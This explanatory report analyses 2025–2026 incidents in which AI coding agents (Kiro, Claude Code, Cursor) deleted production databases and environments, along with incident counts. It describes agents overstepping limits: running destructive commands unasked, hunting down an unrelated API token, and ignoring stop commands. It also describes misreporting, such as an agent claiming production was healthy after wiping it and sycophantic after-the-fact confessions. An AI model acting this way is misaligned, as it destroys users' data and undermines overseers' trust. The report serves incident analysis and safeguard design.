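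There is some reason to expect that an engineer would have acted differently from Kiro. Engineers who work on Cost Explorer know that customers depend on it and that a rebuild will take it offline. Kiro's prompt may have included neither fact. The engineer in this case also believed that the role's permissions were narrow, so would have had little reason to run a command that would delete a live environment. Kiro may have had no such belief and could have just tried the command.

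In Amazon's favour, software without a language model can do far more damage. A 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, and Engadget notes that Amazon traced it to a bug in its automation software. But Amazon blamed the software for that outage and did not blame Kiro for this one. The two explanations look inconsistent unless Amazon can show that Kiro requested and received the engineer's approval before the deletion, which would mean the tool had not malfunctioned.

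LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) concludes that human error is "technically" probably the right description, but that responsibility becomes less clear as engineers supervise work they once did themselves. Kashif Nazir, an architect at the software company Cloudhouse, told LeadDev that he worries less about agents writing insecure code than about "agents being handed permissions no one properly thought through". Amazon's diagnosis helps with that problem because a company can correct an access role more reliably than it can predict what an agent will choose. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* records only that Kiro was "reportedly implicated".

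### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon and the Financial Times soon disagreed again, this time about the role of AI-assisted code changes, not deletion, in outages on Amazon's shopping site. Citing Business Insider's report of internal documents, NDTV reports that Amazon lost 120,000 orders on 2 March, when customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible. It lost another 6.3 million on 5 March, after a change went live without formal documentation and approval. A document for a meeting about the outages originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that someone removed those words before the meeting; *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026)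 credits CNBC with reporting the removal. Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, that an engineer had followed bad advice a tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. Accounts of the larger loss conflict. NDTV blames the skipped approval process and doesn't mention AI, but heise's *AI coding tools caused outages at Amazon*, citing the Financial Times, reports that AI-generated changes triggered the nearly six-hour outage in early March, which Roytburg dates to 5 March. Amazon's reply covers incidents from only about a week, while the deleted words described a pattern over several months, so the reply doesn't show that they were wrong.

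The controls that followed were also in dispute. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president for the site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shop. NDTV describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 critical systems, in which engineers needed two people to review a change and had to record it in an approval tool. An automated system would also check changes against Amazon's central reliability rules. Tom's Hardware reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both the 90-day programme and Amazon's denial could be accurate if the two-person rule applied to every change on those systems, with or without AI. Such a rule could have stopped the undocumented change of 5 March, but it would not stop an agent from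 deleting an environment directly, as Kiro reportedly did, unless Amazon also removed that permission from the engineer's role.

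## Two developers who lost live data through infrastructure and migration commands

In February 2026, Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, an online community that teaches data engineering and machine learning. In July, another developer's agent emptied the live database of a personal website. Both developers had given the agent access to production, but neither had asked it to delete anything there. Each agent ran a routine command that acted on the wrong system.

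### Terraform and its state file

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, runs its course platform on AWS and manages it with Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that builds and removes cloud systems. Terraform uses text files that list what should exist, such as a database, a private network and some servers. The command `terraform plan` lists the changes needed to make the cloud account match those files, and `terraform apply` carries them out.

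If a file describes one database and the account contains three, the description doesn't identify which of them, if any, it refers to. Terraform therefore keeps a second file, called the state, which links each entry in the description to a particular object in the account. According to HashiCorp's *State*, Terraform stores this file on the developer's own computer by default, although HashiCorp recommends keeping it online.

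If the state file is missing, Terraform has no record of what it built, so it plans to create everything in the description, even if all of it is already running. According to HashiCorp's *Provisioning Infrastructure with Terraform*, `terraform destroy` removes everything the current folder manages and uses the state to find the real objects. Replacing the state file therefore changes what the command will delete.

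### From a new laptop to `terraform destroy`

Grigorev described the loss in his alexeyondata newsletter post *How I Dropped Our Production Database* and later in a Rootly interview, *Hey Claude, where's my database?* The wording of the agent's messages differs slightly between the two accounts, but the main events are the same.

Grigorev was moving the website of a second project, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. The agent advised him to set it up separately, but he decided to add it to the Terraform project that already managed the course platform, because sharing a private network would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. This meant a mistake with the new site could also damage the platform.

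At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev had Claude Code run `terraform plan` and then `terraform apply`. The plan listed about a hundred resources to create, when he expected five or six. He had switched off the permission prompts, so the apply started while he was still taking this in. He stopped it and asked the agent why it was creating so much. The agent replied that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. Grigorev had recently changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one. He had assumed it was in S3, AWS's online storage.

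By then Terraform had created some duplicates alongside the real platform. Grigorev told the agent to find and delete them with the AWS command-line tool. He told Rootly that he also warned it not to touch production and asked to see the list first. Meanwhile, he archived the Terraform folder on the old laptop, including the state file, and copied the archive to the new laptop. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old.

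The agent unpacked the archive into the folder it was working in, and the old state file replaced the new one. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then had trouble deleting the duplicates and wrote that it would run `terraform destroy`. It reasoned that removing the resources through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler" because Terraform had created them. Grigorev thought that made sense and let the agent go ahead.

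This reasoning would have been sound before the agent unpacked the archive. The state file on the new laptop listed only what Terraform had just created, so the command would have removed the duplicates and left the platform alone. The state file from the old laptop, however, listed the platform. Grigorev writes that the command deleted more than the duplicates, but it may not have deleted any of them, because the old file dated from before they existed.

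The course platform went down. When Grigorev opened the AWS console, the database, the private network, the servers and the load balancers (which spread visitors across servers) were gone. The database had held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries from every course on the platform. Grigorev asked the agent where the database was, and the agent confirmed that it had deleted it.

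Terraform normally lists the changes it is about to make and waits for approval. Grigorev's timeline describes the destructive command as "auto-approve", which means Terraform skipped this step, just as Claude Code had skipped its own approval prompts. The list would have included the course database, and he would have had a good chance of spotting it.

Grigorev's instruction to leave production alone failed for a different reason from Jason Lemkin's code freeze. Lemkin had banned all changes, so the agent broke his rule by changing anything. Grigorev's instruction only worked if the agent could tell which resources were production, and after the swap the agent used a command that would delete production, treating it as a way to remove duplicates.

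Grigorev wrote that "this incident was my fault" because he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he hadn't tested. That is fair regarding the access and the missing prompts. But the agent made the swap, and the command that unpacked the archive was probably still in its prompt when it proposed the destroy. Grigorev told Rootly that, working by hand, he would never have put the production state in that folder and then run destroy, "because I know exactly what that does". Nolan reports that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when her article appeared.

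### How Grigorev got the database back

At first Grigorev wasn't worried, because AWS took a snapshot of the database every night at 2 a.m. But the console showed no snapshots. The event log had an entry for that morning's backup, but nothing opened when he clicked on it.

A customer who deletes a database on AWS can choose to keep its automated backups. Otherwise, AWS also deletes the backups in the same region, and it warns in its documentation, "You can't recover these backups." Grigorev, who teaches Terraform, had not known that deleting the database would also delete the backups.

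Grigorev's support plan didn't let him report a technical fault, so around midnight he upgraded to one that added about 10% to his AWS bill. Support replied within about 40 minutes. The deletion request had also covered the snapshots, but AWS still had a copy that he couldn't see. After a call of up to an hour, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team, and the snapshot appeared in his account about 24 hours after the deletion. While he waited, he rebuilt the rest of the platform. The restored database had 1,943,200 rows in the table of course answers alone.

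Grigorev reports that all the homework was visible again. If AWS restored the 2 a.m. snapshot, anything students submitted in the next 21 hours would be missing, but he doesn't mention a gap. Before AWS found the copy, he had been working out how to rescue the course then in progress, and thought the records of older courses might be lost for good.

The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), refers to "significant data loss", although Grigorev had his database back more than a week before the entry's date. Anyone counting such cases from short summaries could easily record a day's outage as a permanent loss.

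### What Grigorev changed

Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He has the agent produce a plan, reads it himself and runs any command by hand. This takes him longer, but he says he doesn't want to give up agents altogether because they save him so much time.

He also moved the state file to S3, so that a new laptop would start with the right record. This would have prevented the February accident, since the plan would have listed five or six new resources and there would have been no duplicates to clean up. It does not make `terraform destroy` safer, because with the production state always in place, the command would delete the platform every time.

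The new website has its own Terraform project, which limits the damage. Grigorev told Rootly that the development and production versions of the course platform had shared one state, so a single command could remove both. He would like to separate them fully but considers the extra cost and work too much for someone working alone, and he kept everything in one AWS account. He relies instead on deletion protection and on backups that Terraform doesn't control. An automated job restores the latest backup to a new database each night and runs a simple query on it, so he should find out about a broken backup before he needs it.

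### The Supabase database that Prisma emptied

The second case became public through a Reddit post titled "and just like that Opus 5 ultracode wipes the entire database". Opus 5 is one of Anthropic's models, and ultracode is a mode of Claude Code. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July and names the poster as Alone_Ad_3375. The developer decided to try Claude Code after hearing a lot about it, and wrote that it wiped the database "within 10 mins".

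The most detailed report is Antipov's (2026) *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). The developer was reworking a website's comparison pages and connected the agent directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to look through the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content by itself.

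The site used Prisma, a toolkit that connects an app's code to its database. When a developer changes the database's structure, for example by adding a table for blog posts, Prisma can save the change as a migration, a file of database commands. The files build up in a folder, and running them all in order on an empty database should recreate the current structure, but not its data. A reset deletes everything in an existing database and then rebuilds the tables from the migrations.

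Developers use resets to start again with test data. But older versions of Prisma suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they couldn't manage, as Madden (2026) points out in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* on Prisma's blog.

Prisma also resets a database during some other tasks. Before comparing the migrations with something else, it runs them in a spare database, called the shadow database, to see what structure they produce. Prisma usually creates and deletes this database automatically. Many hosting companies don't allow that, so the developer has to set up the spare database and give Prisma its address. Prisma clears whatever is at that address at the start of each run. Prisma's *About the shadow database* warns developers not to use the address of their real database, because Prisma might delete all the data in it.

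The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, a command that compares two versions of a database's structure, and specified the live Supabase database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied it and began rebuilding it from the migrations folder, which was out of date. The reset affected all 22 tables and deleted almost 130 records about tools, 21 saved comparisons, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, no longer existed because no migration in the folder created them.

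The outdated folder may explain why the agent ran the command. It is sensible for someone repairing a database's structure to compare it with the migrations and see how they differ.

A year earlier, Prisma (2025) had added a check that recognises Claude Code and several other agents and asks for explicit confirmation before a destructive command. The announcement's example was the plainly destructive `prisma migrate reset --force`. A comparison doesn't look destructive, but Madden writes that Prisma clears the shadow database without any prompt.

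### What the backups saved

According to Antipov, backups saved only part of the data, and the developer also used information that survived elsewhere. The AI Incident Database describes most of the content as "recovered or rebuilt". The site still needed an unplanned reconstruction. In *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), the security company Secure.com says the recovery was possible because the data happened to be recreatable.

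The developer could write the records about tools again, but only users could supply the reviews and likes, and it's unclear whether those came back. The consequences were limited because this was a personal project, and a count restricted to company systems would probably leave it out.

The developer complained that weaker models had worked on the same project without wiping anything. This does little to show that Opus 5 is more dangerous, because those models may never have had the same access or needed to run this command.

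### Whether the agent mistook the live database for a test one

Antipov writes that the agent mistook production for a temporary environment. Prisma did treat the live database as disposable, but the agent may not have thought it was. It needed to supply a second database address and could have reused the one it had without understanding what Prisma would do to that database.

An earlier case, which the blogging software company Wisp described on 10 July, provides better evidence of this. An agent had deleted a production database with the same command, and Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* draws on the transcript that Claude Code had saved on the developer's machine. The agent had picked up production credentials from a settings file in an abandoned copy of the code. It gave Prisma the production address both as the database to inspect and as the shadow database.

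Just before running the command, the agent wrote, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Afterwards it reported, "Prod is completely healthy." Seventy-two seconds after the command ran, a customer logged in to the empty database and got a new account.

That agent correctly identified the database as production but misunderstood the command. Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* notes that the word "diff" suggests comparison. If the agent in the Supabase case made the same error, a clearer label on the production database would not have helped, because the agent would still have thought it was only reading data. The agent did recognise the damage afterwards and told the developer straight away.

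People make this mistake too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, posted in a support forum run by the hosting company Railway, azarapersi wrote "I ran" the command and reported losing every table. yura250292 (2026) reported the same mistake on 22 May in *Production Data Loss*. The mistake also emptied yousefnijim's 37-table database (*Production PostgreSQL data wiped*) and left bushmasterhtps with only Prisma's own list of migrations (*Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*). Agents may have recommended or run some of these commands, but azarapersi's wording suggests that a person ran that one.

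Madden argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" and blames the tools. He has a product to promote, Prisma 8, which has neither a reset command nor a shadow database, but he is also criticising his own company's earlier software. His criticism of the shadow database seems right, because a command that sounds like a comparison shouldn't be able to empty a database without confirmation. His argument is weaker for DataTalks.Club, one of his examples, because `terraform destroy` is accurately named and Terraform normally requires confirmation.

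### The wrong record and the wrong address

A test environment can also contain a path to real data. According to InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* (2026), a developer told Claude Code to test fixes on a copy of a project without changing the original. The copy contained 614 folders that were really pointers to the original files. While clearing the copy, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes.

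Grigorev's agent relied on an old state file that didn't match the job. The file described the course platform correctly but didn't list the duplicates. `terraform destroy` includes no address or database name, so it would have looked the same with either state file in the folder, and reading it more carefully would not have revealed the mistake. To catch it, Grigorev would have had to check Terraform's list of what it was about to delete, or the state file itself.

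In the Supabase case, the command mistakenly set the live database's address as the shadow database's, and a permission prompt could have shown this to the developer. But recognising the danger required knowing that Prisma erases whatever database is at that address, and someone trying Claude Code for the first time might well have approved a command called `diff`.

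## PocketOS: a database and its backups deleted in nine seconds, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments, customers and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's production database. The backups listed by the company's hosting provider, Railway, disappeared too. Railway recovered the data about two days later.

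Most of the details come from the founder, Jer Crane, who posted *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X the next day. Railway gave its side in a blog post, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Crane and Railway agree that the agent found a key on the developer's machine and that a single request was enough to delete the database, but they disagree about the key and the backups.

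### From a staging fault to a deleted volume

The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment when it hit what Crane calls a credential mismatch. Although nobody had asked it to delete anything, it decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which on Railway is the storage where a database keeps its files. It needed an API token (a key for Railway's API) to do this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. It then used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, to send Railway a `volumeDelete` instruction with the volume's ID. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

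Crane doesn't explain the mismatch, but one common fault would help explain the agent's choice. Some database programs, such as Postgres, save a password with their data when they first start. If someone later changes the password in the app's settings, the two no longer match. Deleting the storage and starting again fixes this, and does little harm if the database holds only test data. If this was the problem, the agent's repair was crude but could have worked, provided the volume belonged only to staging.

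On Railway, it may not have. Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance* describes each environment's data as separate. But its *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from its "instance" in one environment, and the delete request removes the volume. A support reply in damienen's forum thread *Volume Limit Counting Issue* explains that one service's volumes in several environments count as a single volume. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer looked for a request that deletes only one instance and found none.

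So staging and production may have shared one volume ID, in which case an agent that correctly looked up the staging volume would have deleted both. The agent could also have picked the wrong ID from a list. Abdelwahab writes only that the agent called `volumeDelete` on "a production volume".

Cursor's agent used a token it had found by itself, a clear example of what Anthropic calls "overeager" behaviour. Replit's agent and Kiro did their damage with access that someone had given them, knowingly or not, whereas Cursor's agent decided on a step it had no token for and searched for one. A developer who checked only the permissions meant for the agent would have missed this danger, because the token was there for another purpose. An employee who found the same token would probably have wondered what it was for. The agent may have had only the file's contents to go by, and Railway accepted the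 token.

The case looks only a little like an escape from a test environment. The agent did search for a token, but the mismatch may have been an ordinary fault in the settings, and Crane doesn't describe any barrier meant to keep the agent away from Railway's API.

### How far the token reached

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services, through Railway's command-line tool. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) mistakenly describes it as an AWS key. The request Crane published shows that the token was sent to Railway's API, where an AWS key would not have worked. Railway also identifies the token as one of its own.

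Crane complained that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it allows everything. Abdelwahab replied that Railway has narrower tokens and that this one had the broadest scope available. Railway's *Public API* lists the choices:

| Token | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can reach, in all workspaces |
| Workspace | Everything in one workspace, such as a team's |
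| Project | One environment of one project |
| OAuth | Whatever a user grants to an outside app |

Crane was therefore wrong that nobody could limit a token to one environment. But his other complaint, that he couldn't limit a token to one type of action, seems right. A staging token would have been safer, but if the domains he needed to manage were live, he would have needed a token for production. A project token for production could apparently also have deleted the production volume.

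Abdelwahab accepts some of the blame, writing that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane says the process gave no warning that the token could delete volumes, and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. Like the Amazon engineer who misjudged a role, he had granted much more access than he thought.

### Why the backups went with the volume

Railway's volume backups are snapshots. According to Railway's *Backups*, they are incremental and "copy-on-write", meaning a snapshot shares unchanged data with the volume and takes up extra space only for what differs. Snapshots help if a faulty update damages the data, but they don't protect against losing the volume. Railway warns that "Wiping a volume deletes all backups."

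Crane considered it misleading to call such copies backups, and he has a point, since many people buy backups for this situation. At least one other customer had noticed the problem. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, tlonny described often wiping test volumes and worried about wiping production by accident, "only to discover backups are gone too". A reply said there seemed to be no way to prevent it.

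Railway's account of PocketOS's backups is slightly different. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion spread from the volume to the records of its backups, "making the backups look unavailable" in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. It hasn't said which copy it used for PocketOS. Two months earlier, AWS had similarly found a snapshot that Alexey Grigorev couldn't see. In both cases, the hosting company had a copy that the customer couldn't restore without help.

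The most recent copy PocketOS could restore by itself was three months old, which is the weakest part of Crane's case against Railway. The warning was in Railway's documentation, although Crane calls it "buried", and a nightly export to another company's storage would have limited the loss to a day's bookings.

### The weekend without bookings

Crane reported the deletion to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. Cooper answered, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible." Crane published his post more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In it he complains that Cooper had not responded publicly, which seems inconsistent with the reply he quotes.

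By then PocketOS was running again on the old copy, but reservations and new customer accounts from the previous three months were missing. On Saturday, people arrived at the rental companies to collect cars and the staff had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies piece together their bookings from calendars, confirmation emails and records at Stripe, which handles card payments. Companies that had joined PocketOS recently had no accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected sorting that out to take weeks.

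Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces a message from him dated Monday, 27 April. Time zones may explain the difference. So the 30 hours often cited for this case are how long Crane had waited when he wrote his post. The software was down for less than 30 hours, and the recent records were missing for longer.

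Cooper told ABC News that restoring the backups took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact. This suggests PocketOS lost the weekend mainly because nobody who could restore the data was working on it. Abdelwahab said PocketOS got back "all their data". PocketOS probably still had to transfer to the recovered database any bookings its customers had entered into the old copy over the weekend.

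Early reports, such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, end with PocketOS working from the three-month-old copy, but the AI Incident Database entry includes the recovery.

### Whom people blamed

Crane blamed both Cursor and Railway, and thought Railway's failures were "arguably worse" because they affected every customer with production data there. He cited Cursor's advertised "Destructive Guardrails", which he said were supposed to stop commands that could damage production. He also listed earlier complaints about Cursor, including one from December 2025, when a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode after an agent kept running commands against a user's explicit instruction.

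Crane doesn't say whether Cursor prompted him to approve the `curl` command or which approval setting he was using. This is a serious gap in his case against Cursor. A prompt would have shown him the word `volumeDelete`, which is much easier to recognise as dangerous than the `diff` command that emptied the Supabase database. If he had switched the prompts off, he had removed one of the protections he accused Cursor of failing to provide. His complaint is much stronger if Cursor was supposed to prompt him and didn't.

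Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions had called an old part of the API that lacked Railway's delayed deletion. Many people online blamed Crane himself. Baba Aissa (2026) took the headline *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") from one such reaction. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time the data was restored.

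The best argument against Railway is that its dashboard already had the safeguard its API lacked. A customer who deleted a volume in the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Abdelwahab defends the older arrangement on the grounds that customers' automated scripts relied on Railway carrying out requests immediately. But a faulty script can delete the wrong volume just as a person can, so Railway had reason to protect against that long before agents.

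Crane also wanted Railway to require, before any deletion, a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a text message to the owner. He asked for this because an agent could send an ordinary API confirmation itself. The requirement would probably have saved his database, but it would also hold up every legitimate script that deletes volumes. Delaying the deletion lets those scripts carry on and still gives the owner time to undo a mistake.

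### What Railway and Cursor changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from 1 May, announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab writes that the company also delayed deleting the volumes' backups. If the new rule had been in place in April, Crane could have undone the deletion himself on Friday afternoon.

A company that takes more than two days to notice the deletion could still lose the volume and its snapshots. In May, Railway added point-in-time recovery for Postgres, which lets customers restore a database to any moment in the previous few weeks. But Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* still warns that if someone deletes the volume or project, only copies the customer has exported elsewhere will survive.

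Progress on tokens is less clear. Abdelwahab promised that Railway would look again at how it presents the choice, but the token types listed in its documentation still don't include one that can only manage domains. Railway would prefer agents to use its remote MCP server, a connection for AI tools with short-lived tokens and a fixed set of actions. Crane had criticized this server in his post, although his agent never used it. Abdelwahab claims that with fixed actions "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That is too strong, because an agent can misuse an action it is allowed to take, and an agent using the server could still find an old token in a file.

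On the Monday after the deletion, Cooper promoted a product called Guardrails as relevant to the incident. Railway had released it on 3 April, three weeks before the deletion. At the end of April it had two rules, which let administrators restrict public web addresses and public network connections, so it would not have prevented the deletion. ABC News wrongly attributed Railway's new protections to Cursor.

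Cursor made its own relevant change in June but didn't present it as a response to PocketOS. In a mode called Auto-review, Cursor runs commands from an approved list immediately and runs others in a sandbox if it can (Cursor, 2026). A classifier checks the rest and can allow the command, try another approach or ask the user. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) records that this became the default mode, and that Cursor describes the approved list and the classifier as best-effort protections rather than a hard security boundary. A request containing `volumeDelete` should be one of the easier ones for a classifier to judge.

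Crane has kept using agents. He told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" but that he had thought he was protected.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and the reply made the case famous. It began with what looks like a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", and continued, "that's exactly what I did". The agent also wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". According to the reply, the agent had assumed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the environments shared a volume ID, and hadn't read Railway's documentation.

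Crane treated this as testimony, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". heise online called it an "almost minute-by-minute log", but the published text contains no times.

The agent loop gives good reason to doubt that the model's explanation described how it had chosen the command. When Crane typed his question, the harness added it to a prompt that already contained the task, the rules, the command and Railway's answer. The model then produced a plausible reply to all of that. Its only record of how it had chosen the command was anything it had written down at the time. A stranger who read the same conversation and knew about the damage could have written a very similar explanation. Models may sometimes be able to report on their own earlier processing, but nothing in this reply required that ability.

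The question also affects the answer. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes the general point that models produce text from the current conversation and patterns in their training, and that agents can be sycophantic. An angry customer who has lost a database is unlikely to get a defence of the deletion. Posts on Cursor's forum show the same tendency. In *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*, a user rejected the agent's apologies and demanded to know how it had reached its decision. The agent called its logic "completely flawed and destructive" and offered to explain "exactly how" it had come to "that terrible conclusion". In *Dropping my local db, even with instructions to avoid destructive operations*, another agent answered with "I sincerely apologize! You're absolutely right".

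Part of the PocketOS agent's confession also goes beyond its own evidence. The rule the agent quotes forbids destructive "git commands" unless the user asks for them. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command. The agent didn't break that rule as written, although it clearly ignored the rule's purpose. Crane writes that the rules in the reply are consistent with Cursor's standing instructions and PocketOS's own project rules, so a broader rule may have existed, but he doesn't publish the full set. Whether one existed matters because an agent that breaks a clear rule is a different problem from one that acts where no rule applies.

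The confession still has some value where outside sources support it. The wording of the git rule matches Cursor's documented instructions, which is reasonable evidence that the rule was in the prompt. The remark about a shared volume ID is a useful lead because it can be checked against Railway's documentation, which makes it look plausible. The confession can't show whether the agent believed that the volume was only for staging, or whether it considered the rules before it acted.

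In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper Security, calls the agent's explanation "revealing" and concludes that the deletion was an access control failure. His conclusion is sound, but the token and the published request are enough to support it, whatever the agent said.

A record of the session before the deletion would be much better evidence. It would show which files the agent opened, whether it looked up the volume's environment, and what it wrote just before sending the request. If Railway's software returned a list with "production" beside that ID, the agent had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. Wisp had a record like this for the earlier Prisma deletion, but Crane published no such record from his session.

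Someone with the whole session could also test the confession by asking the model Crane's question many times in different words. If a neutral question produced a different reason from an angry one, the original explanation would deserve little trust. Consistent answers would be somewhat more convincing, although the model could be making the same wrong inference each time. Customers have reason to be just as careful when an agent describes the damage it has done, since Replit's agent wrongly told Jason Lemkin that he could not get his data back.

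## How often such deletions happen

StackGen found at least nine cases in which agents destroyed live systems or data. A few months earlier, Cyera had counted 65 deletions. In a survey for Spacelift, which sells software for automating infrastructure, 93% of respondents reported at least one infrastructure incident caused by reliance on AI tools. These figures could all be right, because StackGen counted cases of destroyed live systems or data, Cyera counted deletions of almost anything an agent can erase, and Spacelift asked about a much wider range of problems. None of the figures measures the chance that an agent will delete a particular company's database.

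### Cyera's 65 deletions

Cyera collected 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. They came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, the security press, safety research and online threads where practitioners discuss failures. The company used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group the records, and its researchers then reviewed the results by hand. They verified 344 incidents relevant to businesses. In 188 of these, an AI system caused harm in a company's production systems with no attacker involved.

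Cyera classed 59 incidents as poor access control, which includes agents that bypassed restrictions or took over a developer's wider permissions. It classed 22 as exposing data or secrets and 137 as doing real-world damage. These counts add up to 218, 30 more than the 188 incidents without an attacker. Some incidents may belong to two classes, or Cyera may have drawn the classes from the larger group of 344.

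The article's text and chart also disagree on the damage class. The text gives 65 deletions, 30 service disruptions, 23 cases of hidden corruption and 19 of financial harm, which add up to 137. The chart gives 69, 30, 29 and 10, which add up to 138, although its caption gives 137. The text is probably the better source, since its figures match the stated total and Cyera repeats them in a longer version of the article.

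Using a model to label the records may have introduced other errors. MIT also uses language models to classify incidents, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that they occasionally invent details. Cyera's manual review should have caught many such mistakes. But its longer article, published a month after Railway had recovered PocketOS's recent data, states that some of that data was permanently lost.

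Cyera's total is much higher than StackGen's, probably mainly because Cyera uses a broader definition. One of its examples comes from a bug report on GitHub, a site where developers share code. A user reported that Claude Code had deleted much of their Windows drive during a session left unattended for about 40 minutes. A count of live systems could leave out this case and the one in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, in which an agent reportedly erased months of work that may have been worth more than many databases.

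The different periods probably explain less. Cyera found only 27 incidents of all kinds between January and November 2025, then a sharp increase from December. StackGen's count also covers the months of that increase and continues into the summer of 2026.

### What enters the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public archive based mainly on news reports. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) explains that the database's editors combine reports of the same event into a single entry. Anyone can submit a report, and people review the submissions, according to NIST-published slides about the database.

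The database added 109 entries between February and April 2026, seven of them about failures of agents and workflow software, according to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*. Five of the seven involved agents that reportedly deleted something:

| Case | What the agent reportedly deleted |
|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The course platform, its database and snapshots |
| Kiro | The environment behind AWS Cost Explorer |
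| PocketOS | The production database |
| Google Antigravity | A user's entire D: drive, while clearing a project cache |
| Claude Cowork | A folder with 15 years of family photos, while organising a desktop |

Only the first three involved an organisation's live systems, so the three months of entries contain five cases under a broad definition and three under a narrow one.

Atherton's August *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) covers the next three months, when the database added 148 entries. Eleven were grouped under agents and cybersecurity. In one, an agent reportedly tried to delete a Meta employee's emails despite her commands to stop. In another, a ransomware operator reportedly used a language model to target a production database. That incident would fall outside StackGen's description because it involved an attacker.

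The number of new entries in a quarter isn't a reliable measure of how many incidents happened in it. The Kiro outage happened in December 2025 but was added to the database in the spring. The Supabase deletion happened on 28 July, but its entry number, 1676, comes after the summer batch, which ends at 1618.

The editors' interests also affect the totals. Atherton noticed reports of AI-generated media around Kosovo's election and searched earlier local coverage for more cases. At least 15 of the summer's entries are about Kosovo, more than in the entire agents and cybersecurity group. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. If an editor searched developers' forums as persistently for deleted databases, the number of recorded deletions would probably jump too.

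Automated collection produces much larger totals. The home page of the OECD's AI incident monitor, *AIM*, showed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A hazard is something that could plausibly lead to harm, and one of that month's entries records Elon Musk's warnings that AI might cause human extinction. In 2025 the monitor was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. At that rate, it would add 1,140 reports, the total number of incidents then in the AI Incident Database, in about three and a half months.

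### Surveys of companies

Surveys can pick up incidents that companies never made public, but the results depend heavily on what respondents think an incident is. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a not-for-profit organisation, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, and 65% reported at least one AI agent-related incident in the previous 12 months. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire.

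The Alliance describes these events as "AI agent-related incidents", while Token Security's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) calls them "security" incidents. The difference matters for accidental deletions because a manager who thinks of security as keeping intruders out might not count a database deleted by the company's own agent.

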